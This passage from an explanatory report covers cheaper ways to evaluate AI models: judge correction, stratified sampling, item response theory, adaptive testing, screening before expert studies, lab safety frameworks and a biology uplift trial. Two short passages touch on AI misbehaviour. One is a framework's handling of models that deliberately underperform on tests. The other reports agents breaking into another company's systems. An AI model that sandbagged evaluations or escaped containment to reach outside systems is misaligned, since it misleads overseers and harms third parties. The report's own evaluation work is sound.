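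According to the same paper, the saving can be larger when the evaluated model is weak, when grading is much easier than the task, or when there is enough data to train a specialised grader. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model it grades, the maximum reduction in expert grades rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2/ε. A tenfold reduction therefore requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model.

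Some real judges appear to be far from that, based on figures from earlier sections. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. Ignoring ties, for a model that wins half of its comparisons, ρ is 2 × 0.657 − 1 = 0.31. Adding the grader's results to 200 expert comparisons would then give an estimate about as precise as 222 expert comparisons alone. If single experts are right 82% of the time, even a perfect judge would have a ρ² of only 0.41, because it can't predict their mistakes.

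The saving can also shrink as models improve. Given its correlations with human ratings in JUDGE-BENCH, GPT-4o would save about 40% of the human ratings needed for translations from 2020 and 5% for translations from 2023.

### Sorting the answers before sampling

A simpler method uses the judge's scores without subtracting anything. The team sorts the answers by score and divides them into, say, ten equal bins. Experts grade 20 randomly chosen answers from each bin, and the team averages their grades. If the bins differ in size, the team samples more answers from the larger ones and gives those bins more weight in the average.

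This is called stratified sampling. A plain random sample might by luck include too many answers with low scores, and the λ formula corrects for that afterwards. Stratified sampling prevents it from happening. (The model still answers every question. Choosing fewer questions for it to answer is a separate strategy.)

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested both approaches on answers that people had already graded. They hid the human grades, revealed only those each method selected, and compared each method's estimate with the average of all the human grades. Three of their datasets record which of two responses people preferred. The fourth, AttributedQA, covers 19 systems that each answered 1,000 questions and cited evidence. People checked whether the evidence supported each answer.

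With a quarter of the human grades, sampling from ten bins reduced the mean squared error on the preference data by 7% to 38% compared with sampling without bins. The reduction was 66% for one AttributedQA system. The judge presumably made fewer mistakes than that system did.

Once the answers were sorted into bins, correcting the estimate as well added little, because the two methods mostly use the same information. Liu and colleagues used all the human grades to work out the best fixed linear correction for each bin, which no real evaluator could do. Even this reduced the remaining error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. A more realistic correction, with its weight estimated from the sample, changed the error by between −2.5% and +0.5%. On the preference data without bins, similar corrections had reduced the error by 5% to 38%.

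Stratified sampling needs enough expert grades to fill the bins. One dataset had four kinds of task, so using ten bins for each made 40 groups. With 100 grades, 30 of the groups got just two each. Five bins per kind of task worked better.

### Sending experts the doubtful answers

A team could save more by having experts grade mostly the answers that the judge is likely to misgrade. If all the answers in a bin are clearly bad, a few grades are enough to confirm it, and the experts can spend their time on bins that mix good and bad answers.

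To do this, the team has to know which bins are mixed before the experts grade them. Liu and colleagues estimated this from the judge's scores. On AttributedQA this reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. It worked best for a system whose five lowest bins contained no disagreement among the human grades, so grading answers there was wasted effort. The error increased most for a system whose top bin had judge scores of almost 1, although people had accepted only 77% of the answers in it. Because those scores implied that the bin was hardly mixed, it received 5 expert grades instead of 25.

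Experts can also grade a small pilot sample first, and the results can guide how the remaining grades are divided among the bins. Liu and colleagues spent about a fifth of the budget on the pilot. Because its results were noisy, they averaged the allocation based on the pilot with the one based on the judge's scores. This had a lower error than using the judge's scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems on AttributedQA, but in only one of eight cases on the preference data.

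The pilot also made the stated uncertainty too small. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the system. When the pilot alone decided where the grades went, the figure was 75% to 91%. One reason is that the pilot grades affect how many more grades a bin gets, and therefore their own weight in the final average, which introduces a bias. Another is that with so few grades, the estimate of the variance is often much too low.

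Active methods choose individual answers instead of bins. Each answer's chance of going to an expert depends on how unsure the judge is about it, and the team weights each grade by one divided by that chance so that the answers the judge is unsure about don't count too much. These methods assume that the judge is unsure about the answers it gets wrong. Liu and colleagues tested one called RobustASI, which had a lower error than its random-selection version for 18 of the 19 systems but beat simple stratified sampling for only four. It controls only the average number of expert grades, and it went over budget in about 48% of runs.

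Sites that rank models by public vote have a related problem, because they choose which two models each visitor compares. In October 2026, the mathematics ranking on one such site, Arena, had so few votes that the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29 (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*).

Their method combines a judge's predictions with the votes and lets the site use earlier votes to choose which models to compare. The site must know how likely it was to choose each pair. They prove that, unless the judge is perfect, the stated uncertainty can be trusted only if the site keeps choosing some pairs at random. In synthetic tests, the method reduced costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

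### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

All these methods are designed to give an unbiased estimate. A team with few expert grades may get closer to the true score by accepting a small bias to reduce variance.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) corrects a machine judge's grades by finding the combination of three numbers that best fits all the grades: the model's failure rate, the share of failures that the judge catches, and the share of good answers that it wrongly fails. With few expert grades, the best fit may give the judge implausible rates, so the method keeps both of the judge's rates within a range.

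The ranges come from the expert grades. If experts find 20 failures and the judge caught 17 of them, its true catch rate is probably between 72% and 91%, and the method excludes values outside that range. More expert grades make the range narrower. Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals, so each range has roughly a one in four chance of missing the true rate, which can bias the result.

The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't divide the answers into groups. A version that set separate limits for answers the judge was more confident and less confident about reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with few expert grades. An evaluator who has to defend a pass mark to a regulator may still prefer an unbiased estimate with a wider interval.

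Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, note that the gains from the λ formula are often small in practice, partly because a judge can be accurate on some questions and misleading on others, so that its overall correlation with the experts is near zero. Their method finds the questions on which the judge is informative and ignores its grades on the rest. This requires a visible feature, such as the subject, that the team can use to tell the two kinds of question apart.

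A team can also combine several cheap signals. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, use judges' scores, disagreement between judges and the model's own confidence to estimate scores for subgroups, such as the hardest mathematics problems. They report that the method was between 2.73 and 11.03 times as efficient as their baseline on eight benchmarks. But these were established benchmarks with answer keys, such as MMLU and GSM8K, so the results may not hold for work that only experts can grade.

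### Comparing two models

To find out which of two models is better, a team can correct the difference between their scores directly. The ρ in the formula is then the correlation between the difference in the experts' grades for the two models' answers to each question and the difference in the judge's grades. A judge may be good at telling easy questions from hard ones, which helps with a single model's score, but bad at telling two good answers apart.

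Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested this on six sets of machine translations. With scores only from GEMBA, a language model judge, intervals that should have contained the true difference between two systems 95% of the time did so only about 30% of the time. Correcting the estimates with human scores brought this close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from the human scores alone. Having the two systems translate different texts instead of the same ones increased the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

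A sampling method can score individual models more accurately and still be worse at identifying the best one. In Liu and colleagues' study, moving expert grades to the bins that looked mixed gave more accurate scores for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. But with 100 grades per system, this method picked the wrong system as the best 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for ordinary stratified sampling. With 250 grades, the error rates were 2.8% and 0.9%. Rankings depend on the differences between scores, and errors shared by two systems cancel out when their scores are compared. The uneven sampling made the errors less alike, so less of the error cancelled out. The mixed pilot rule did better than both methods, picking the wrong system 0.6% of the time with 250 grades.

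Machine grades still need correcting when they agree closely with expert grades. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated comparisons in which there was no real difference and tested the judge's scores without correcting them. With ratings on a short scale, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually describe as almost perfect.

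### A procedure for evaluators

These results suggest a simple procedure:

1. Finish the judge's prompt and rubric using other answers, then let the judge grade everything.
2. Decide how many expert grades to buy. For a model that scores about 70%, a standard error of 2.5 points takes 336 expert grades without a judge. With ρ² = 0.375, it takes about 210. If there is no earlier data from which to estimate ρ², plan for the larger number.
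3. Sort the answers into five to ten bins by the judge's score, or fewer if the sample is small. A pass-or-fail judge gives two bins. Choose answers at random from each bin, in proportion to its size.
4. Have experts grade these answers without seeing the judge's scores.
5. Average the experts' grades, weighting each bin by its size, and report an interval. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 expert grades for the standard formulas, and at least 50 in each group if the team corrects each group separately. With fewer, they use a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data many times. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 expert grades.
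6. Calculate ρ² from the sample before using the judge again. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.
7. Buy a new sample of expert grades for each new model, because the judge's bias may be different. To compare models, give them the same questions and have experts grade both models' answers to each sampled question.

The procedure saves almost no expert grading if the judge's grades correlate only weakly with the experts'. At a correlation of 0.2, combining 200 expert grades with the judge's grades gives an estimate about as precise as 208 expert grades alone. The procedure also saves nothing if experts will grade every answer anyway, and little if they will leave few answers ungraded.

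Producing the extra answers can also cost more than the expert grades they replace. In the worked example, adding 1,000 extra answers made the estimate from 200 expert grades as precise as one from 291. At $100 a grade, that saves $9,100, so the team loses money if each extra answer costs more than about $9 to produce and grade by machine.

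## Testing with fewer questions

Correcting a judge with expert grades doesn't reduce the number of answers the model has to produce. Asking fewer questions means there are fewer answers to produce and fewer to grade. Many questions in a large benchmark provide the same information as others, so a few well-chosen ones can represent the whole benchmark.

### Why a few questions can be enough

Suppose three models have taken a test with six questions.

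| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | wrong |
| 5 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Score | 5 | 4 | 2 |

All three models pass questions 1 and 2, so removing those questions would lower every score by two marks without changing the models' order or the gaps between them. Question 6, which every model fails, doesn't affect the order either. Questions 3 and 4 separate the models in the same way, so the team needs only one of them.

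The team could therefore test a fourth model on questions 3 and 5 alone. It would count question 3 twice, to cover question 4, and add two marks for questions 1 and 2. This rule gives A, B and C their exact scores at a third of the cost.

### Item response theory

Real results are less tidy, since a strong model sometimes misses an easy question. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, works with probabilities instead. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

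1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − b))),

where s is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is the question's discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The discrimination sets how quickly the chance rises with ability. Take a question with b = 0.5 and two models with abilities 0 and 1. If a = 2, their chances are 27% and 73%, so the question separates them well. If a = 0.2, their chances are 47.5% and 52.5%, and the result is close to a coin toss for both.

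Software estimates these numbers from the results of models that have already taken the whole test. For a new model, the software keeps a and b fixed and finds the ability that best fits the model's answers.

How much a question helps to measure a model depends on the model's chance p of passing it. Statisticians define the question's information as

a²p(1 − p),

and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information. With a = 1, a question that the model has a 50% chance of passing has information of 0.25. If the chance is 99%, the information is 0.0099, so the evaluator would need about 25 such questions to learn as much. At 100% it is zero, as with questions 1 and 2 above.

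Adding up the information in this way assumes that questions have nothing in common except the ability they measure. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that real questions overlap in other ways, so each extra one adds less than the formula implies.

The fixed cost can be high because, according to *BayesAME* (2026), reliable estimates of difficulty and discrimination require results from hundreds or even thousands of models. These results are public and free for popular benchmarks, but they don't exist yet for a test that experts have just written.

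### HELM and tinyBenchmarks

The first large savings came on collections of short questions. Stanford's HELM, released in 2022, tested 30 models on 42 kinds of task for a total of about $100,000. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues found in 2023 that evaluators could cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still get nearly the same ranking. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, tests every model with little computing and then uses more on the best ones. A method called Anchor Points groups questions by how confident past models were in the right answer, and tests a model on one question from each group. With 1 to 30 questions, it could rank 87 combinations of model and prompt on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

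In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) shortened MMLU from about 14,000 multiple-choice questions to 100. They fitted item response theory to the answers of about 300 models and sorted the questions into 100 groups that called for similar abilities at a similar level. They kept the most central question from each group and weighted it by the size of the group, much as question 3 counted twice in the example. Their software also predicts a new model's results on the questions it did not answer, and combines this estimate with the weighted one. On about 100 other models, the average error was around 2 percentage points, and it exceeded 4 points for only one model.

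Choosing 100 questions at random gives a somewhat larger error. For a model that scores 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. The average error is about 0.8 times that, or 3.7 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 330 random questions. Random sampling alone could therefore have made MMLU about 40 times shorter at this level of error, and the careful method made it about three times shorter again. An average error of 2 points is too large to rank two models that are only a point apart.

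*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compared ways to choose between 2% and 50% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The average error was 3.9 points for random selection, 3.3 for tinyBenchmarks, 5.0 for Anchor Points and 2.9 for the paper's own method, BestRand.

### Adaptive testing

A fixed set of questions can't suit every model, because questions that separate weak models are too easy for strong ones. In adaptive testing, which some exams for people also use, each answer decides the next question:

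1. Start with a guess at the model's ability, such as the average for past models.
2. Ask the unused question with the most information at that ability.
3. Grade the answer and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every question has a discrimination of 1. The first question has a difficulty of 0. If the model answers correctly, its estimated ability rises to 0.40, so the next question has a difficulty of 0.40. Another correct answer raises the estimate to 0.74, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.07. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same procedure for safety tests.

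In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tried adaptive testing on snapshots from the training of six models, using question difficulty and discrimination estimated from 102 other models. To check whether a score reflected skill beyond a single benchmark, they used it to predict each snapshot's rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. The predictions were off by an average of 8.8 places with 50 adaptive questions, 15.2 with 50 random questions and 9.1 with 500 random questions. Scores from the 50 adaptive questions also fluctuated less between neighbouring snapshots than scores from 500 random questions.

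Part of the gain comes from avoiding bad questions. A question with a wrong answer key has low discrimination, meaning it separates models poorly, so the software rarely picks it. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in adaptive sets of the same size. Adaptive tests can also vary in length. For one model on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, reaching the same precision took about 20 questions early in training and over 80 midway through.

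Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, found smaller savings across many datasets. Adaptive testing needed on average 53% fewer questions than random selection to reach the same reliability, and at best 86% fewer. But the test takers were simulated, with abilities drawn from a bell curve, and real models may not fit the formula as well. The saving also depends on having a large stock of questions. On AIR-Bench, a safety test with over 5,000 questions, 31 adaptive questions were enough for 95% reliability, but adaptive testing with a much smaller stock did not reach that level under the same limit on questions asked.

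### Skipping whole benchmarks

Whole benchmarks can be redundant too. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, with scores available for less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. When a group of models had all been tested on the same benchmarks, two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation in their scores.

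Zeng and Papailiopoulos then looked for a few benchmarks that could predict the others. Five, including GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, predicted a model's public scores with a median error of 3.93 points. Five cheaper ones had a median error of 4.55 points. Both figures somewhat understate the error, because the researchers chose the benchmarks using the same scores they later predicted, and counted the five known scores as perfect predictions.

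A more realistic test covered 27 models and used only scores from models released earlier. The median error was 4.83 points with five known scores for the new model and 2.57 with ten. Known scores again counted as errors of zero. For a model with 21 scores, ten known ones would make almost half the errors zero, so the low median is weak evidence of accuracy on the other 11.

### New models that exceed the old ones

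All these methods rely on the results of past models, so they may fail on a model better than any of those models. Suppose a new model, D, can answer every question in the six-question example. The team asks it only questions 3 and 5 and estimates its score as 5, the same as A's. The team never asks question 6, the only one that could have shown that D is better than A.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In one version, they split the models at random into past models and new ones. In the other, they used the weakest half as past models and the strongest 30% as new ones. The table shows the average error in points for some methods when each new model answered 50 questions.

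| Method | New models similar to past ones | New models stronger than past ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, simple average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random questions with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random questions with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression learns from past models how results on the 50 questions relate to the full score. On similar models, it was more accurate than most methods based on carefully chosen questions, which suggests that the choice of questions matters less than how the evaluator uses the answers. On stronger models, its error was about three times that of a simple average. tinyBenchmarks came closer to the simple average on stronger models but no longer beat it. With 100 questions, its error was 2.1 points on similar models, close to what Polo and colleagues had reported, and 3.4 on stronger models,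 compared with 3.1 for a simple average of random questions.

The last method in the table uses the λ formula for correcting a judge, but replaces the judge's grades with predictions from past models' answers. As with a poor judge, poor predictions make the score less precise but don't bias it much. This was the only method that still beat the simple average for stronger models, but the gain was small. It reduced the error for these models by an average of 12.6% with 50 questions and 2.3% with 200.

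Zhang and colleagues also write that random sampling beats every method when given twice as many questions. Their averages support this for stronger models, where the error was 3.1 points with 100 random questions and 4.0 with the best method using 50. But for similar models, the best method using 50 questions was more accurate, with an error of 2.7 points compared with 3.3 for 100 random questions.

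Defenders of small subsets can reply that few evaluators face such a large jump. The experiment used the weakest half of the models to predict the scores of the strongest, whereas a developer can usually include last month's models when testing this month's. Polo and colleagues came closer to this situation by treating the most recent quarter of the models as the new ones, and the error on MMLU stayed below 2 points. However, a newer model on a public ranking isn't always better than the older ones, so this test may have been too easy.

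The other reply is to update the difficulty estimates regularly. Hofmann and colleagues recommend this because questions that no past model has solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so an adaptive test of a better model soon reaches questions it can't rank by difficulty. Updating the estimates requires running strong new models on the full test, which reduces the saving.

Truong and colleagues try to reduce this cost by predicting a question's difficulty from its text. Their predictions worked about as well as difficulties estimated from models' answers. But they had removed every question that all the models got right or all got wrong. Their study therefore doesn't show whether the method can rank the difficulty of questions that no past model could answer, and a test of a better model needs such a ranking.

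The evidence supports using small subsets for routine work, such as testing hundreds of similar snapshots during training. Randomly chosen questions are safer for testing a claim that a new model is the best yet, and the evaluator can calculate the score's standard error without assuming anything about past models.

### Choosing tasks for agents

The savings have been much smaller for agents, which is unfortunate because each agent task costs far more to run than a short question. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only tasks that agents have solved between 30% and 70% of the time. This follows from the information formula, since p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%.

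On seven benchmarks, the rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. That makes testing about 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper if every task costs the same (Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5). Rankings from the remaining tasks had an average correlation of about 0.94 with rankings from the full benchmark. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the full score includes the remaining tasks.

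There are several reasons why the saving is so small compared with HELM's:

- Agent benchmarks are short to begin with. One version of SWE-bench Verified in the study had 50 tasks, and the rule kept 21. A cut of 100 times would have left half a task.
- The tasks have little in common. The average correlation between agents' results on two tasks was between 0.03 and 0.30, depending on the benchmark, so one task can rarely stand for another.
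- Single results are noisy, and most of the benchmarks recorded only one attempt per task.
- An agent's results depend on its scaffold as well as its model, so the tasks have to work for new combinations of the two.

Ndzomga also chose the 30–70% range aiming to remove about half the tasks, and didn't look for the smallest subset that would keep the ranking. So 3.5 times is not a proven limit.

The rule was more dependable than choosing tasks at random, although random subsets of the same size matched it on average on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, the rule's correlation averaged 0.92, while random subsets averaged 0.81 and the worst fell to 0.54. But the rule needs enough tasks of middling difficulty. SciCode, a scientific programming test, had only four such tasks out of 65, and the rule's correlation on it was 0.74.

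Smaller tests predicted agents' rankings better than their scores. Across five kinds of test, the best selection methods kept the rank correlation between 0.90 and 0.96, while the share of the variation in full scores that they could predict fell from 0.90 to as little as 0.54. A company choosing between agents may need only the ranking, but a regulator who wants to know whether an agent can complete 80% of a dangerous set of tasks needs the score.

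Ndzomga estimates that the rule also requires running between five and ten agents on the full benchmark first, and a new full run after a large jump in ability. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares the rule with fourteen ways of choosing tasks without using other agents' results.

### What small subsets miss

Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running a benchmark can show where a model fails and whether it may have seen the test data before, neither of which a predicted score can show.

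A short test can easily miss rare failures. If a model makes a dangerous mistake on one question in 200, it will make about 70 on a test with 14,000 questions, but a random set of 100 of those questions has a 61% chance of including none of them. A subset chosen to separate models may be even worse at catching rare failures, because it leaves out questions that nearly every past model passed. Those questions don't help to rank models, but a developer would want to know if a new version failed one.

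Small subsets also give little information about individual subjects. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a 100-question subset averages fewer than two questions per subject. If a model scores 70% in a subject, measuring that score with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 84 random questions. Doing this for all 57 subjects would take almost 4,800 questions, about a third of the full test.

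## Cheap tests first, expert studies where they matter

A short test that misses rare failures can still be useful if a more thorough one follows when the result matters, so no single test has to be cheap, reliable and accurate at once. An evaluator can run cheap automatic tests on every model and pay for experts only when their findings could change a decision. Doctors screen for many diseases this way, giving everybody a quick test and doing a biopsy only on the few people whose results look worrying.

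### What a screen saves and what it misses

Suppose a company makes 200 versions of its models in a year and wants to find any that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Ten of them could, although the company doesn't know this. An automatic test costs $5,000 per model. It misses 20% of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of the safe ones. Every model it flags goes to an expert study, which costs $200,000 and which we assume, for now, always gives the right answer.

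The screen flags 8 of the 10 dangerous models and 19 of the 190 safe ones. Screening costs $1 million and studying the 27 flagged models costs $5.4 million, for a total of $6.4 million. Studying all 200 models would cost $40 million.

The other two dangerous models never reach an expert. The company therefore misses 20% of the dangerous models, the same share as the screen does, and a better study can't reduce that. It can only get worse. If the screen misses a share m₁ of the dangerous models and the study misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the two stages together find

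(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂).

With m₁ = 0.2 and m₂ = 0.1, they find 72%.

The company can miss fewer dangerous models by lowering the score at which the screen flags a model, but then it flags more safe ones. In the middle row of the table, the screen misses 10% of the dangerous models and flags 30% of the safe ones.

| Plan | Dangerous models missed | Safe models studied | Studies | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
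| Strict flagging score | 2 of 10 | 19 | 27 | $6.4 million |
| Lower flagging score | 1 of 10 | 57 | 66 | $14.2 million |
| Study every model | 0 of 10 | 190 | 200 | $40 million |

Finding the ninth dangerous model costs an extra $7.8 million and finding the tenth costs another $25.8 million, nearly all of it spent on studies of safe models.

In practice, the company also has to find out the screen's miss rate by sending some unflagged models to the experts. With the strict score, 173 models go unflagged, two of them dangerous. Studying ten of the 173 at random would cost $2 million and have only an 11% chance of finding at least one of the dangerous models.

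A screen can also stop being useful as models improve, because once every new model scores above the flagging score, every model needs a study. This has largely happened in biology. According to a METR (2026) note by one of the people who ran the laboratory trial described below, companies used to rule out risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Models now beat experts on most of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities a model needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

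### How much accuracy each decision needs

Many decisions never need the expert stage, because they tolerate some kinds of bias. Suppose an automatic test overrates every model by 8 points.

A company choosing between two models can ignore this, because a bias that is the same for both leaves the better one ahead.

Someone tracking progress can ignore a judge's bias if it stays the same over time. If a developer's last three models truly score 40, 50 and 60 and the judge adds 8 points to each, the measured scores are 48, 58 and 68, and the rise of 10 points per model is still correct. But if the developer switched to an unbiased judge before testing the third model, the scores would be 48, 58 and 60, and progress would seem to have almost stopped.

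Deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is harder. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model whose true score is at least 65. If the test overrates models by 8 points, a model with a true score of 60 will get 68 and seem to need the safeguards. If the test underrates them by 8 points, a model with a true score of 70 will get 62 and be released without them. These mistakes happen even if the error is the same for every model, because the threshold is fixed. The developer could set the threshold using scores from the biased test, but would first have to know which of those scores correspond to real danger.

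Far from the line, even a poor test is good enough. Let T be the threshold, S the measured score, b the largest bias the test is likely to have in either direction, and s its standard error. The score settles the question, with roughly 95% confidence or better, if

|S − T| > b + 2s.

With T = 65, b = 8 and s = 2, a score below 53 or above 77 is decisive, so only models that score in between need an expert study.

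Even then, the developer may do better to skip the study and add the safeguards. Suppose the safeguards would cost $10 million in engineering time and lost customers, and there is a 30% chance that the model is safe without them. The expected waste is $3 million, so a study that showed for certain whether the model needs them would be worth up to $3 million. If the chance were 10%, the study would be worth at most $1 million.

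### OpenAI's rule for moving to experts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for models that could cause severe harm, uses two kinds of capability test. The first kind, "scalable evaluations", are automatic tests of proxies for a dangerous ability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that a model may have become dangerous. "Deep dives" then check what the automatic tests found. They can include attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. When it announced the policy, OpenAI said it was improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep pace.

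The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In biology and chemistry, a model is rated High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. An automatic test can only approximate this, because it depends on what people manage to do with the model.

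Before release, OpenAI runs the automatic tests on every model the policy covers. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can recommend a deep dive. Under the framework, a deep dive is "appropriate if SAG needs additional evidence in order to make a recommendation". No score triggers a deep dive automatically, and the group has the same discretion over models that may be close to Critical.

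An automatic trigger would be easier for outsiders to check, but it would send a model to experts even when the test was plainly at fault. The larger risk is that the screen misses a model it should flag, as in the example. If a model stays below every indicative threshold, the group may conclude that it is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action, so experts may never study it.

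OpenAI tries to keep its screening tests from missing capabilities by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, with the highest settings and the best scaffolds available. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, the framework requires either a way of testing that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities.

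OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a good score on them doesn't prove that the model has it. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out that a model crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as if it had. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a case where this happened quickly. After a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, the company concluded in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released.

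Treating a model as dangerous when its risk is uncertain makes sense if a study would take months and the consequences of being wrong are serious. But a company that does this with every uncertain model pays for safeguards that some of them don't need, and its customers get more refusals.

### Anthropic and its outside reviewers

Anthropic describes the dangers of its models in Risk Reports and relies heavily on outsiders for the expert stage. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines one from February 2026. That report was based partly on Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability and on monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR's reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

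Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access to the company and that Anthropic was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. A team that already has access can start investigating without waiting for a worrying test score.

But much of what such a team finds may stay secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant. Readers who see only the conclusions can't judge how accurate they are. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators inside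 a company may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

There is one public price for outside work of this depth. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). In a post that October, METR put the cost of model use for those six days at about $400,000 and estimated that a two-month investigation would cost $10 million or more. At the same daily rate, model use would cost about $4 million over two months, so the estimate allows for heavier use or other costs.

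METR was investigating an incident, not testing a capability. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and a capability study might involve far less reading. Still, $400,000 would pay for 80 runs of the $5,000 screen in the example.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory is to give it to some beginners and not to others. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran it in the summer of 2025.

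The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with some of their safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours' training in using such models beforehand. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours. They attempted five tasks, three of which represented the core work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group anyone was in.

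Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

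Automatic tests had suggested something more alarming. According to METR, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Biologists and experienced forecasters who predicted the trial's result expected 27% of the people with models to complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. (OpenAI's own verdict had been milder. When it released o3, OpenAI judged that the model did not reach High in any area.)

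Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Beginners may not know what to ask or when the model is wrong, whereas experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and can often spot a bad answer. The beginners may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those who had them never uploaded a picture. Yet people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how to handle equipment. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became surer that a model would have helped.

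### What the trial could rule out

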